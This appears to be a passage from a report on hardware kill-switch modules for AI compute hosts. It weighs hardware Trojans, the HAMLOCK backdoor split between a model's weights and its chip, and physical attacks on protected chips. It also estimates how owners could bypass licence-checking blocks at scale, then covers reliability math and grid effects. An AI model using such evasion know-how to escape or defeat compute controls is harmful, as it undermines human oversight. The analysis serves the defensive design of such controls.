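Removing the update path protects against stolen update keys and flaws in the update process. The manufacturer writes the program into permanent memory, and it can be changed only by replacing the module. Suppose a company has 10,000 modules and each replacement takes an hour. Repairing one flaw would then take 10,000 hours, or about six years for one full-time technician. In the meantime, attackers could exploit the flaw in modules that hadn't been replaced, and each replacement would give an insider another chance to interfere.

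It might be better to divide the module into two parts. A small permanent core would check stop orders and licences, monitor the housing and control the relay. A separate, updatable processor would handle tasks that change often, such as classifying the computing load. This processor could send the core a request to stop the host but couldn't close the relay or cancel a stop.

A malicious update could then cause false trips or hide an abnormal load, but a valid stop order would still work. The core could contain a flaw that only replacement would fix, though its small size would make such a flaw less likely and formal verification more practical.

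### Hidden circuits

Verified boot and formal verification don't help if the factory builds a different chip from the one the engineers designed. Somebody at the factory or an outside design company could add a hidden circuit, known as a hardware Trojan, that stays inactive until it receives a rare signal. In a kill switch, it might hold the relay closed, leak a key or stop the host when a rival chooses.

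Ordinary factory tests look for random defects, so they are unlikely to produce the signal that activates a circuit hidden by an attacker. If the signal were a secret 64-bit number, finding it by trying a billion values a second would take up to 585 years. An attacker could also make a wire too thin, so that it fails under heavy use, without adding any circuit.

An attack called HAMLOCK shows how hard such changes can be to detect. Researchers at the University of Tennessee and the University of Florida split a backdoor between an image-recognition model and the chip that runs it, according to Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026). They changed the weights of at most three neurons in the model so that those neurons produced unusually high values when an image contained a chosen pattern. One small circuit in the chip detected the high values,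 and another forced the model to give the attacker's answer.

The simplest version of HAMLOCK worked every time on images with the pattern. Without the malicious chip, the altered model misclassified fewer than 1% of those images as the attacker wanted, and two tools for detecting tampered models found nothing. HAMLOCK doesn't target kill switches, but an attacker could similarly split an attack on one between the firmware and the chip. An auditor who tested the firmware on a clean chip might find nothing wrong, so auditors need to test it on the delivered hardware.

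Public guidance is still developing. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, includes threats to management controllers but leaves the supply chain to a separate project.

### Can inspectors find altered chips by sampling?

The most direct check is to grind a chip down layer by layer, photograph each layer with a microscope and compare the images with the design. This destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. If 1% of units are altered, and imaging never misses an alteration, the chance that 300 random units include at least one altered unit is

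1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%

If imaging detected only half of the altered units examined, this would fall to 78%, and inspectors would need to examine about 600 units to get back to 95%.

The method is much less effective against an attacker who alters only a few units. The table assumes a production run of 100,000 units and perfect imaging.

| Altered units | Chance that 300 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
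|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | About 300 |
| 100 | 26% | About 2,950 |
| 10 | 3% | About 25,900 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 |

If the module is part of an accelerator that costs $30,000, destroying 300 units costs $9 million and destroying 25,900 costs $777 million. A small separate chip would be much cheaper to destroy, and easier to image because it has far fewer transistors to compare with the design.

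In Petrie's threat model, the attacker needs 10,000 or more chips. If an attacker altered that many in a production run of a million, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including an altered chip. An attacker who only wants to keep a model running on a few servers could alter the modules in those servers, and any affordable sample would probably miss them.

Random allocation can make this kind of targeting harder. Suppose the attacker alters 10 of the 100,000 modules but can't control where they go. If the buyer chooses eight at random for a server, the chance that the server gets an altered module is about 0.08%. This protection disappears if somebody can swap the modules afterwards, so the buyer needs to protect them until installation and check each one's cryptographic identity then.

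Even the identity check can't detect a hidden circuit that was in the chip before it received its keys. Using chips from different factories would help, as in the FlexHEG proposal, where three processors act when two agree. A Trojan in one processor could then neither block a stop nor cause one by itself, as long as the circuit that combines the votes is sound.

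## How have protected chips and modules fared under physical attack?

Imaging a chip can confirm that it matches its design, but can't show how long the design would resist a determined attacker. Nobody seems to have built a complete kill-switch module, so there are no published attacks on one. The best evidence comes from attacks on pay-television cards, payment terminals, microcontrollers and servers. Most of these devices exist to keep a secret, so an attacker can succeed by extracting it even if the chip is ruined, whereas someone attacking a kill switch usually needs the chip to keep working.

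### A blocked off switch and a broken chip

Anderson and Kuhn describe an early case involving a kind of off switch in pay-television cards. The cards arrived with every channel enabled, and the broadcaster then sent a signal to turn off the channels that the subscriber hadn't paid for. The card needed a higher voltage from the decoder to record the change, and subscribers blocked that voltage, in some cases with a piece of tape. They could then cancel their subscriptions and keep watching. The off command failed because it depended on power that the attacker controlled. A relay that needs power to stay closed avoids this mistake, because cutting its power opens it.

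Anderson and Kuhn's main example is the DS5002FP, a microcontroller from Dallas Semiconductor. A European signals security agency had described the series as the most secure processors on general sale. Each chip encrypted its external memory with its own key, and external alarms could make it erase that key. Kuhn broke it in a student laboratory in less than three months, using an ordinary PC and about $300 of other equipment. He extracted all the secrets of some pay-television systems and opened a code lock that Germany's information security agency had supplied as a challenge. Anderson and Kuhn don't record a reply from Dallas.

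The attack exploited the way the processor reacted to data from its external memory. It didn't involve opening the chip or breaking its encryption algorithms, so the alarms had nothing to detect. Giving each chip its own key added little protection, because the same cheap equipment worked on the next chip.

Manufacturers sometimes leave sensors unused. One family of smartcard processors could detect an abnormally slow clock, but the detector raised so many false alarms at power-up that the cards' operating system stopped using it.

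### Certified payment terminals

*Thinking inside the box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) describes attacks on two card terminals widely used in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Both had passed Visa's security evaluation. A terminal could pass if defeating its tamper detection cost more than $25,000 per unit. It could also pass if inserting a device to steal PINs would cost that much, take more than ten hours or trigger detection. The researchers found that neither terminal met any of these conditions.

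The researchers bought two of each model online for less than $20 apiece, one to study and one to attack. The taps needed only a bent paperclip, a needle and a short piece of wire, and took minutes to attach with practice. A small circuit board recorded the data. For a BBC programme, they obtained a journalist's card details and PIN in a London shop, with the owner's consent, without triggering the tamper sensors.

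The terminals protected the banks' keys fairly well, but the customer's PIN travelled unencrypted along a poorly protected wire. Banks had chosen cards that couldn't encrypt it, saving perhaps $1 on each of 70 million accounts. Someone who had worked on a similar product told the researchers that the individual parts met or exceeded industry best practice, but their designers had no guidance on how the parts fitted into the overall security. A kill switch would have the same flaw if its relay wire were exposed.

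In reply to the researchers, Verifone, which by then owned Dione, passed responsibility to Visa, the bankers' association APACS and the British intelligence agency GCHQ. APACS denied that the evaluations were defective, said that tampering was harder than the researchers claimed, and kept the terminals in use. GCHQ, which oversees Common Criteria certification in Britain, said that a laboratory had "evaluated" the Ingenico terminal but no national body had "certified" it. Ingenico didn't answer the researchers' questions, and Visa didn't acknowledge their paper.

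Drimer and colleagues partly blame a system in which manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories that test their products. They propose that the certification body pay a reward of $10,000 or $100,000 for each flaw, depending on the level of evaluation. Independent testing is even more necessary for a kill switch, since both its manufacturer and its owner may prefer an easy test.

### A chip offered for attack

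Raspberry Pi took a more open approach with the RP2350, a microcontroller released in August 2024 with glitch detectors and a coprocessor that double-checks critical steps. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip's one-time-programmable memory within a month. Nobody did, so it doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It then received four valid entries and paid the full prize for each, $80,000 in total. Hextree, a security company that Raspberry Pi had hired, found another attack.

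All five attacks required physical access:

| Method | Outcome | Raspberry Pi's response |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting the memory's power | Disabled debugging came back on, exposing the secret | No mitigation at the time; a later revision would probably fix it |
| Voltage glitch | The chip ran unsigned code | Owners could turn off the function involved |
| Laser pulse | The chip ran unsigned code | No mitigation at the time; a later revision would probably fix it |
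| Imaging with an ion beam | The attackers read memory cells, but only in combined pairs | Store secrets in a form that hides them from this method |
| Electromagnetic pulses (Hextree) | Protected memory became readable | Owners could disable the USB bootloader, but would lose USB updates |

Muench, Cullen and colleagues later published these attacks in *Security through Transparency* (2025), a paper at a security conference. One of the winners had spent several months on his attack and hit many dead ends.

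Even at their highest sensitivity, the glitch detectors missed enough voltage glitches to make an attack feasible. The electromagnetic pulses affected too small an area to disturb the detectors. Raspberry Pi afterwards lowered its estimates of how well the detectors worked, how hard it was to cause several faults in a row, and how much a laser attack cost.

Raspberry Pi then strengthened the chip, and Plin (2026), in *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, broke the new revision. He attacked a single chip, with its glitch detectors at maximum sensitivity, and recovered a 128-bit test secret. His equipment cost about $250,000, though an attacker might be able to spend less. He had to destroy part of the chip's package to prepare it, but once he had calibrated the equipment, restoring debug access took as little as five seconds. Plin reported the attack to Raspberry Pi in July 2026 and concludes that firmware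 can't fully prevent it.

The chip stores eight copies of the setting that disables debugging, but a single register can override the setting while the chip is running, and Plin attacked that register. A kill switch could have the same weakness if thousands of protected circuits fed their outputs into one unprotected gate.

A second contest, launched in July 2025, tested whether measurements of the chip's power use could reveal an encryption key. Nobody had won after almost six months, so Raspberry Pi removed one of the defences (*RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*, 2026). In November 2026, after the final deadline of 31 October, Tattikota and Immler claimed in *Side-Channel Analysis of the RP2350 Challenge 2* (2026) to have extracted the key. They used a modified but otherwise ordinary development board and a laboratory oscilloscope, which could record 5 to 10 million encryptions in one or two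 days.

Raspberry Pi hasn't endorsed Tattikota and Immler's result. They say the organisers wanted all of their internal software, and that they refused because no licence would have limited its distribution. They offered to let the organisers inspect it instead. After the deadline, the organisers confirmed that they had received several submissions. An unclaimed prize may therefore reflect the contest's terms as much as the chip's security.

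### Attacks that manufacturers exclude

Nearly thirty years after the Dallas attack, researchers found another cheap way to exploit encrypted memory outside the chip. AMD's SEV-SNP encrypts a customer's data in server memory so that the server's owner can't read it. In 2025 they broke it with Battering RAM, an interposer, or small circuit board, that sits between the processor and a memory module. The board cost less than $50, according to TechRadar.

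AMD and Intel replied that they hadn't designed their protected environments to resist physical attacks. The researchers considered the problem a fundamental limit of how both companies encrypt large amounts of memory. In September 2026, AMD gave much the same reply to a fault-injection attack on servers with newer DDR5 memory, and said it didn't plan to release mitigations. An AI host that relied on SEV-SNP to enforce its licences would therefore be vulnerable to attack by its owner, which is another reason for the module to keep its keys and decision logic inside its own chip.

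AMD also considers optical attacks on its older 7-series FPGAs "outside the threat model". In February 2026 it issued a bulletin about researchers who had reconstructed complete circuit designs by observing the chips with light. A September bulletin covered a researcher who had recovered part of a chip's decrypted configuration through the back of the silicon. AMD advised customers at high risk to consider resin, coatings or housings that respond to tampering. Its Versal TR chips have some of that protection built into the package.

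A manufacturer can honestly exclude some attacks, since no one can defend a cheap chip against everything. But if the module's owner would use the excluded attacks, the buyer needs some other protection against them. AMD has also excluded voltage glitching of some processors, although researchers in Berlin used that method in 2021 to extract keys from the security processor inside its server chips.

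### What does an unbroken record show?

Nobody seems to have published a physical break of IBM's 4758, the first module approved at FIPS 140 level 4, or of its successors. How encouraging that is depends on how many capable teams have tried, which probably nobody outside IBM and the intelligence agencies knows. For example, if ten equally skilled teams had attacked the module and failed, and any successful team would have published, an eleventh team's chance of success could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 100 failed teams, the limit would be 3%.

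Teams that break protected chips don't always publish their results. Anderson and Kuhn heard from a source they trusted that at least one American chipmaker had reverse-engineered the US government's Clipper encryption chip soon after its launch. Clipper lost credibility publicly because of a flaw in its protocol. *Physical Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Anderson's 2001 textbook, opens with the cryptographer Brian Gladman's remark that in this field "the closed world is still a long way ahead of the open world".

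IBM's record is therefore good evidence that breaking the module costs more than most academic groups will spend, but much weaker evidence that the module would stop a state. A senior official at a military agency told Anderson and Kuhn that chip designers can't keep a chip's contents from a capable and motivated opponent, and can only make extracting them slower and more expensive.

Anderson and Kuhn knew of only two packages built to resist a funded organisation with unsupervised access, both for verifying arms-control treaties. One was never deployed. The other put earthquake sensors in a steel tube and set the tube in a drilled hole filled with concrete, where the sensors would probably detect any digging. Random inspections provided a further check. This design can't protect an AI host because the host needs cooling, fast data links and repairs.

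### Breaking one unit and breaking ten thousand

Giving each module its own keys forces an attacker to start again on every unit. Most electronic wallets in 1996 instead kept universal secrets in shop terminals, and Anderson and Kuhn warned designers to plan for the theft of those secrets.

The table gives illustrative costs for an attack that needs $250,000 of equipment, which is what Plin's equipment cost. The other costs are assumed, including $30,000 for an accelerator.

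| What the attacker must do | Cost of the first working unit | Average cost across 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Extract one secret that works everywhere | $250,000 | $25 |
| Spend $1,000 on each unit | $251,000 | $1,025 |
| Spend $1,000 on each attempt, ruining half the accelerators | $282,000 | $32,025 |
| Spend $100,000 on each unit | $350,000 | $100,025 |

Attacking the first unit costs about the same in every row, so a demonstration on one chip is weak evidence of what it would cost to attack thousands. Only the last row would exhaust the $1 billion budget in Petrie's threat model, but an attacker who needs just a few servers could afford any of the four.

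The third row is more expensive because the attacker needs working accelerators. Imaging a memory with an ion beam normally destroys the chip, so a key extracted this way is useful only if other chips share it.

Attackers can also destroy some samples while learning how to defeat the rest. Drimer and colleagues needed only two terminals of each model. A team in Cambridge worked out the layout of Intel's 80386 processor in two weeks, and Anderson and Kuhn say such work usually uses about six chips. Designers of nuclear weapons assume that a thief would sacrifice several bombs to get one to work. An owner of 10,000 accelerators could ruin 100, at a cost of $3 million, and still have 99% of them.

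Restricting sales of the module would make it harder for outsiders to practice attacks, but not for an owner who already has thousands of modules. Inspectors could limit the owner's practice by requiring the return of every failed unit.

### Do a thousand blocks reverse the odds?

Petrie argues that his design reverses the usual disadvantage of defenders. An attacker normally needs to find one weakness, whereas here they would have to bypass every one of the thousands of licence-checking blocks without damaging the chip. Suppose there are 1,000 blocks and the attacker has a 99% chance of bypassing each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of bypassing them all is

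0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.00004

On average, the attacker would have to try about 23,000 chips to unlock one. But small changes to the assumptions make a big difference:

| Assumption | Chance of unlocking the chip |
|---|---|
| One attempt at each block, and all must fall | 0.004% |
| As above, with a 1% chance of a flaw that opens every block | Just over 1% |
| A second attempt at each block that survives the first | 90% |
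| One attempt at each block, but bypassing a majority is enough | Almost 100% |

**Shared flaws.** A flaw in one block is probably in every block made from the same design. If the chance of such a flaw is 1%, the chip's total risk is at least 1%, whether it has 1,000 blocks or 10,000. The attacks on the Dallas chip and the RP2350 exploited design weaknesses that other chips of the same revision would share.

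A failed attack must damage the chip or otherwise set the attacker back, or the attacker can try again. Petrie proposes putting the security circuits right beside the logic they control, so that a careless edit could ruin both. That should work better against physical editing than against a glitch that leaves no damage. He also expects glitches to be unreliable and suggests checking licences at random times. Raspberry Pi had similar expectations about glitches before the contest but had to revise them.

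Petrie says in one place that an attacker must bypass every block, and in another that a majority is enough. The number needed depends on what the blocks control. Manufacturers already sell large chips with faulty cores turned off, and an attacker might likewise turn off the cores that stay locked and use the rest. If each of 100 cores has ten blocks, and the attacker has a 99% chance of bypassing each block, the chance of freeing any one core is 0.99¹⁰, or 90%, so the attacker would get about 90 working cores. The blocks would give more protection on paths that the whole chip needs, such as those to its memory.

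Even if all blocks share a physical weakness, an attacker still needs time to exploit it on each one. If an attacker could bypass one block every five seconds, Plin's best time for restoring access on a calibrated chip, a chip with 1,000 blocks would take 83 minutes. One machine would need about 19 months to bypass 10,000 such chips. Ten machines would cost $2.5 million and finish in about two months.

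This example strongly favors the attacker. It leaves out preparation and damaged chips, and an AI accelerator's circuits are much smaller than the RP2350's. Petrie notes that they are too small for most common ion-beam editing tools. Even so, a billion-dollar project could afford hundreds of such machines. The blocks usefully multiply the work on each chip, but the attacker still has the advantage if one method works on all of them.

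### Would mixing designs help?

Petrie's remedy is the mix of block designs mentioned earlier. His four designs depend on different components:

| Block design | Random number generator | Public-key check | One-time-programmable memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main design | Yes | Yes | No |
| No random numbers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shared secret key | Yes | No | Yes |
| No cryptography | Yes | No | Yes |

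No component in the table appears in all four designs, so using all four is an improvement over 1,000 identical blocks. If each design has an independent 1% chance of a flaw that opens all its blocks, the chance that all four have one is 1 in 100 million.

However, the designs all use a counter for the remaining allowance and a gate that stops the chip's logic, and the same factory makes them all. If there is a 0.1% chance of a flaw common to all of them, the total risk can't fall below 0.1%. Mixing the designs would then reduce the original 1% risk by at most a factor of ten, not a million. Petrie hasn't tested whether the designs would fail independently, so the benefit is unknown.

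Three of the designs use the programmable memory, so it needs particular care. The team that imaged the RP2350's memory believes the technique applies broadly to memories of this type. Giving each chip a unique secret would limit the damage, because reading the secret normally destroys the only chip it unlocks.

Petrie acknowledges in a footnote that the design without random numbers has another problem. It records each licence by writing to memory, which needs a high-voltage source that an attacker might disable. The pay-television cards failed in almost the same way. The block should therefore check that it has recorded the licence before adding to the allowance.

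Mixing designs also gives the manufacturer more chances to introduce a bug that stops legitimate work. If each of the four designs has a 1% chance of such a bug, the chance that at least one has it is 3.9%.

The remedy is still worthwhile, especially if separate teams also design different counters and gates. But somebody would need to test it by attacking real chips before a regulator relied on it.

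### The cases side by side

| Target | Protection claimed | What the attack took | Outcome | Maker's or industry's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas DS5002FP, 1996 | Encrypted memory, a different key in each chip, key erasure | Possession; about $300 and a PC; under three months | Secrets of some pay-television systems extracted | None recorded |
| Ingenico and Dione terminals, 2008 | Attack costs over $25,000 or meets another Visa condition | Brief access; simple tools; minutes to attach; two units of each model | Card details and PIN exposed; keys not attacked | APACS disputed the risk; Ingenico didn't answer |
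| RP2350, first contest, 2024–25 | Secure boot, glitch detectors, redundant checks | Possession; equipment from modest to professional; months for one winner | Four winning attacks and one commissioned | Paid every winner and planned fixes |
| RP2350, revised chip, 2026 | Stronger startup code and memory | Possession; about $250,000; five seconds after calibration; one chip | Test secret recovered | Prompt response, according to Plin |
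| RP2350 encryption, 2025–26 | Resistance to power measurements | Possession; laboratory oscilloscope; one or two days of recording | Key extraction claimed | Result not endorsed |
| AMD SEV-SNP, 2025 | Memory encrypted against the server's owner | Access to the server; interposer under $50 | Protection broken | Physical attacks excluded |
| AMD 7-series FPGAs, 2026 | Encrypted configuration | Possession; optical equipment; access to the back of the chip | Designs reconstructed; part of a configuration recovered | Outside the threat model |
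| IBM 4758 and successors | FIPS level 4 housing and key erasure | Unknown | No published physical break known | None needed |

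## How often would the module fail to fire, or fire by mistake?

Most modules would never face an attacker as skilled as the people who broke the RP2350, but all of them would age. A relay's contacts can weld together, so the host keeps running after a stop order. A sensor's readings can drift past the set limit, so the module stops a healthy host. Emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants and on oil platforms fail in the same two ways, and their engineers have standard methods for calculating how often.

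Reducing one kind of failure often increases the other. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes a pipeline with two shutdown valves, one after the other. Either valve can stop the flow, so an emergency stop fails only if both jam. But either valve can close by mistake, so false trips are twice as common as with one valve. Two relays in a row on a server's power cable would behave the same way.

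### Letting the channels vote

A channel is a sensor plus the electronics that turn its reading into a vote to stop. Engineers name each voting rule by the number of votes needed to cause a stop and the total number of channels, as Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) explains. Under "two of three", the host stops when any two of the three channels vote to stop.

Suppose, for illustration, that each channel averages 0.01 hidden failures a year, which nobody notices until the next test, and 0.01 false votes to stop a year. Suppose also that staff test every channel once a year and repair any known fault within a day.

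With one channel, a hidden failure goes unnoticed for half a year on average. The average chance that the module fails when somebody needs it is therefore

0.01 × ½ = 0.005

or 1 in 200. If a regulator ordered 10,000 such hosts to stop, about 50 would keep running. The same modules would cause 100 false trips a year.

With two of three, a stop fails only if two channels have hidden failures at the same time. Ye's formula for the average chance is the failure rate times the test interval, squared:

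(0.01 × 1)² = 0.0001

A false trip needs a second channel to vote wrongly while the first is still waiting for repair. Any of the three can go first, and either of the other two can follow within a day:

3 × 0.01 × 2 × 0.01 × 1/365 = 0.0000016 a year

Across 10,000 modules that is 0.016 false trips a year, or one every 60 years.

These figures assume that the channels fail independently. Channels on one circuit board share a power supply, a batch of components and a technician, so some faults will affect all of them at once. If 5% of faults affect every channel, the two-of-three modules are back to about five false trips a year.

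| Voting rule | Failure on demand, independent faults | False trips a year, independent faults | Failure on demand, 5% shared | False trips a year, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.005 | 100 | 0.005 | 100 |
| One of two | 0.00003 | 200 | 0.0003 | 195 |
| Two of two | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Two of three | 0.0001 | 0.016 | 0.0003 | 5 |

Shared faults mostly increase the kind of failure the rule was meant to prevent. exida, a safety consultancy, notes that they slightly reduce the other kind. For example, one-of-two modules have 195 false trips instead of 200 because a fault that hits both channels causes one stop instead of two. Two-of-three is the only rule in the table that keeps both kinds of failure low. A fourth or fifth channel would add little to it, and finding and removing shared faults would help much more.

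The true share may well be higher than 5%. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations and recommended shares of 11 to 20%, depending on the equipment, where a standard handbook had used 5 to 7%. At 15%, the two-of-three module's probability of failure on demand would be about 0.0008, eight times the figure for independent faults. Their data covers only hidden failures, so the share for false trips could differ.

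### What voting leaves out

Three sensors don't help much if they all depend on one relay. With a relay that has the same hidden failure rate as a channel, the module's total failure on demand is about

0.0003 + 0.005 = 0.0053

A single sensor with the same relay would give a risk of 0.01. The extra sensors roughly halve the total risk, although they reduce the sensors' contribution to it by a factor of about fifteen.

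The relay may also be less reliable than the sensors because it has moving parts. Hauge and colleagues counted 279 hidden failures among 1,120 shutdown valves, but only 65 among 5,921 fire detectors. At the assumed rate of 1% a year, that many valve failures would have taken 25 years to accumulate. A relay in a clean, dry server room should fail less often than a valve on an oil platform, but a designer should measure the relay's failure rate rather than assume it is 1%.

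If a server has two power supplies, each with its own relay, both relays must open to stop the host. This unintended two-out-of-two voting rule doubles the probability of failure on demand to about 0.01. However, if one relay opens by mistake, the host keeps running as long as the other supply can carry the whole load.

The assumption that staff can repair a fault within a day is also doubtful for a sealed module. Staff cannot replace one sensor without opening the housing, so they would have to stop the host and replace the whole module. With three channels per module, 10,000 modules would have about 300 false votes a year, each requiring a replacement. Voting would then replace 100 sudden stops a year with 300 planned ones. That is probably still worthwhile, because the operator can save the work before a planned stop. If staff instead left each faulty channel in place until the next yearly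 visit, a second channel would have half a year on average in which to vote wrongly too, and independent faults alone would cause about three false trips a year across the 10,000 modules.

### How does this compare with ordinary breakdowns?

A hundred false trips a year would hardly stand out among the interruptions a large AI cluster already has. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's record of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of them, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), yet automated recovery kept the run productive more than 90% of the time.

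Meta's later figures allow a closer comparison. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day in a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, 10,000 servers would have 23 interruptions a day, or about 8,400 a year. Single-channel modules would add about 1% to that total, and two-of-three modules with 5% shared faults would add 0.06%.

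*The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that ByteDance's monitoring system detected 44,184 failures in three months on 9,600 GPUs. That is about a hundred times Meta's failure rate per GPU for Llama 3, so the two companies can't be counting the same thing. A regulator would need to define a false trip before comparing one operator's modules with another's.

The cost of each false trip depends on how many other machines have to wait. In ordinary large-scale training, every GPU must be working at once, so one failure sends the whole run back to its last saved copy. Salpekar and colleagues found that with 100,000 GPUs, a failure occurs every 18 minutes and recovery takes up to ten, which leaves only 44% of the time for training. If all 10,000 hosts, with eight accelerators each, work on one run and each false trip sets it back ten minutes, a hundred false trips a year would waste about 17 hours.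 At an assumed $2 per accelerator-hour, that is $2.7 million, while five false trips would cost about $130,000.

Salpekar and colleagues reduce the delay to three minutes by dividing the GPUs into groups, so that the other groups can keep training while one recovers. This makes false trips less disruptive, but it also makes real stops less effective, because the training software handles a host stopped by a kill switch like a broken one, and the remaining groups keep training. An order to stop the run has to cover every group and every spare machine.

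### Testing a switch that nobody wants to use

In the calculations, a yearly test limits how long a hidden failure can last. Without tests, failures accumulate until somebody needs the switch. The table shows this for a single channel and assumes that each full test takes a host out of service for an hour.

| Test interval | Average failure on demand | Hosts out of service at any time, of 10,000 |
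|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.0004 | 14 |
| One year | 0.005 | 1 |
| Five years | 0.025 | Fewer than 1 |
| No tests in ten years | 0.05 | None |

The table counts only the host under test. If the other 9,999 hosts are waiting for it, an hour of testing idles 10,000 hosts instead of one. Operators could avoid most of this lost time by testing a module when its host is already down. At Meta's rate, a server has about 0.84 interruptions a year. If each interruption took one server out of service and they occurred at random, about 57% of servers would have at least one in any given year. The others would need a planned test. The technician would also have to put the repaired host under load before testing, because the test is meant to show that a busy machine stops.

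Partial tests can run more often. The module can check its own sensors and logic every hour, and a server with two power supplies can open one relay at a time while the other supply carries the load. Suppose that monthly partial tests find 90% of hidden failures and a yearly full test finds the rest. The failure on demand falls from 0.005 to

0.9 × 0.01 × 1/24 + 0.1 × 0.01 × ½ ≈ 0.0009

But opening one relay at a time can't reveal a cable that someone has run around both. Only a test that opens both relays at once and checks that the host shuts off can detect it.

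Tests also provide evidence about the failure rate. If all 10,000 modules stop their hosts in one round of tests, we can be 95% confident that the chance of a failure on demand is below about 0.03%. Twenty successful demonstrations in front of a regulator would only show, with the same confidence, that it is below 14%.

### Why these numbers don't describe an attacker

The formulas in IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, use failure rates, repair times, the test interval and the share of common faults. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) lists them for each voting rule, and none has a term for an attacker. Random faults occur regardless of when the stop order comes, but an attacker can choose when to act. An attacker who bypasses the relay the day after the yearly test has almost a year before the next one. If the tests come at random times, the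 attacker can't count on having that long.

Voting can even help an attacker. If an attacker has a 10% chance of defeating each of three channels, and the attempts are independent, the chance of defeating at least two is 2.8%. But if the chance against each channel is 90%, the chance of defeating at least two is 97%, which is worse than with a single channel. Identical sensors, like identical licence-checking blocks, also share weaknesses, so an attacker can use the same method against all of them. Using different types of sensor makes this harder.

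Ye warns that operators who lose trust in a shutdown system may bypass it, temporarily or permanently. Even an attacker who can't defeat the module could therefore set off its tamper sensors repeatedly until the staff wire around the relay themselves. The authoriser should treat a module with many false trips as a possible target of attack, and shouldn't leave the decision to bypass it to the operator.

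### The locks on nuclear weapons

Designers of nuclear weapons face an extreme version of this trade-off. A weapon must always work when the right person orders it, and never otherwise. The United States uses permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from arming until somebody enters the correct code.

There is little public evidence of how often such locks fail. Tegmark and Omohundro write that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was "00000000". They mention it only in passing, and the story is disputed. If it is true, the people in charge feared a lock that wouldn't open more than an unauthorised launch, so they made the lock useless. Plant operators make the same choice when they bypass a troublesome shutdown system.

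An AI kill switch differs from a nuclear weapon's lock in several ways. A weapon sits idle for nearly its whole life, so a lock that has wrongly jammed shut may go unnoticed for years. An AI host works all day, so a false trip is obvious at once, while a fault that would keep the module from firing stays hidden. The government that owns the weapon also wants the lock to work and guards it, whereas the owner of an AI host may be the person trying to defeat the module. An AI host also needs constant cooling, fast data links and a new part every few months, unlike a weapon.

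Captured conventional weapons are a closer comparison in one respect, because the enemy has them. *Kill Switches for Weapons* (Schneier, 2014) links to the law professor Jonathan Zittrain's proposal to build in switches that would disable such weapons. A false trip would harm the soldier whose own rifle stopped working, and an army might reasonably prefer to lose a few rifles to the enemy.

### When thousands of machines stop together

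So far, each false trip has affected one host or one training run. A shared fault or a forged order could stop thousands of hosts in the same second, which would disturb the power grid. When demand suddenly drops, generators briefly produce more power than is used, and the grid's frequency and voltage rise.

Automatic protection has already taken data centres off the grid by accident. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia. The line's protection tried several times to reconnect it, which caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. About 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load left the grid. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a report by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, traces most of the loss to one kind of protection rule. Many data centres count voltage disturbances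 and typically switch to backup power after three within a minute. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 megawatts dropped off. That load stayed off for hours because staff had to reconnect it by hand.

Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* reports that 60 data centres disconnected from the grid. They acted together without a central command because each followed a similar, sensible rule for protecting its own equipment, and the same voltage dips reached all of them. Thousands of kill-switch modules with the same firmware and voltage limit could likewise fire by mistake at the same time.

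Later events were as large or larger. Virginia again lost about 1,500 megawatts of load in February 2025, according to the grid operator PJM, though Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* quotes a NERC engineer's figure of 1,800. On 22 July 2026, a conductor came loose on another line and about 3,800 megawatts of load disconnected, the most PJM has ever experienced. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives preliminary figures of 2,970 megawatts in a first wave and 1,099 in a second about a minute later, which add up to slightly more than 3,800. The first wave raised the voltage, which caused more load to disconnect in the second. The frequency reached 60.092 hertz, above the normal 60, and customers returned their load within half an hour.

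When the computers in these events dropped off the grid, they kept running on backup power. A mass stop by kill switches would have the same effect on the grid but would also stop the computers' work. At an assumed 10 kilowatts each, stopping 10,000 hosts would remove 100 megawatts of load. Operators already cause swings approaching that size. Meta's Llama 3 paper, as quoted by Willison, describes jumps of tens of megawatts when a whole training job starts or stops. Matching the July 2026 event would take about 380,000 hosts, so the danger comes from an order or a fault that reaches a whole region.

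Grid operators are now trying to prevent large computing sites from disconnecting suddenly. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC and PJM both submitted proposals to the federal energy regulator in November. PJM (2026) wants computing sites of 50 megawatts or more to stay connected through brief disturbances. The rule would take effect on 16 January 2027, and existing sites would have a year to comply. A stop order isn't a grid disturbance, so the rule might not cover it. But a module that stopped its host whenever the voltage dipped could put a large site in breach, which is another reason for the module to tolerate short dips.

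To protect the grid during a mass stop, gates inside the accelerators could halt the computing immediately while batteries in the racks spread the fall in power demand over half a minute or so. *EasyRider* proposes using batteries this way for ordinary swings in demand. NERC warns that reconnecting a large load also challenges grid operators, who need to control how quickly it returns.

### Nvidia's objection

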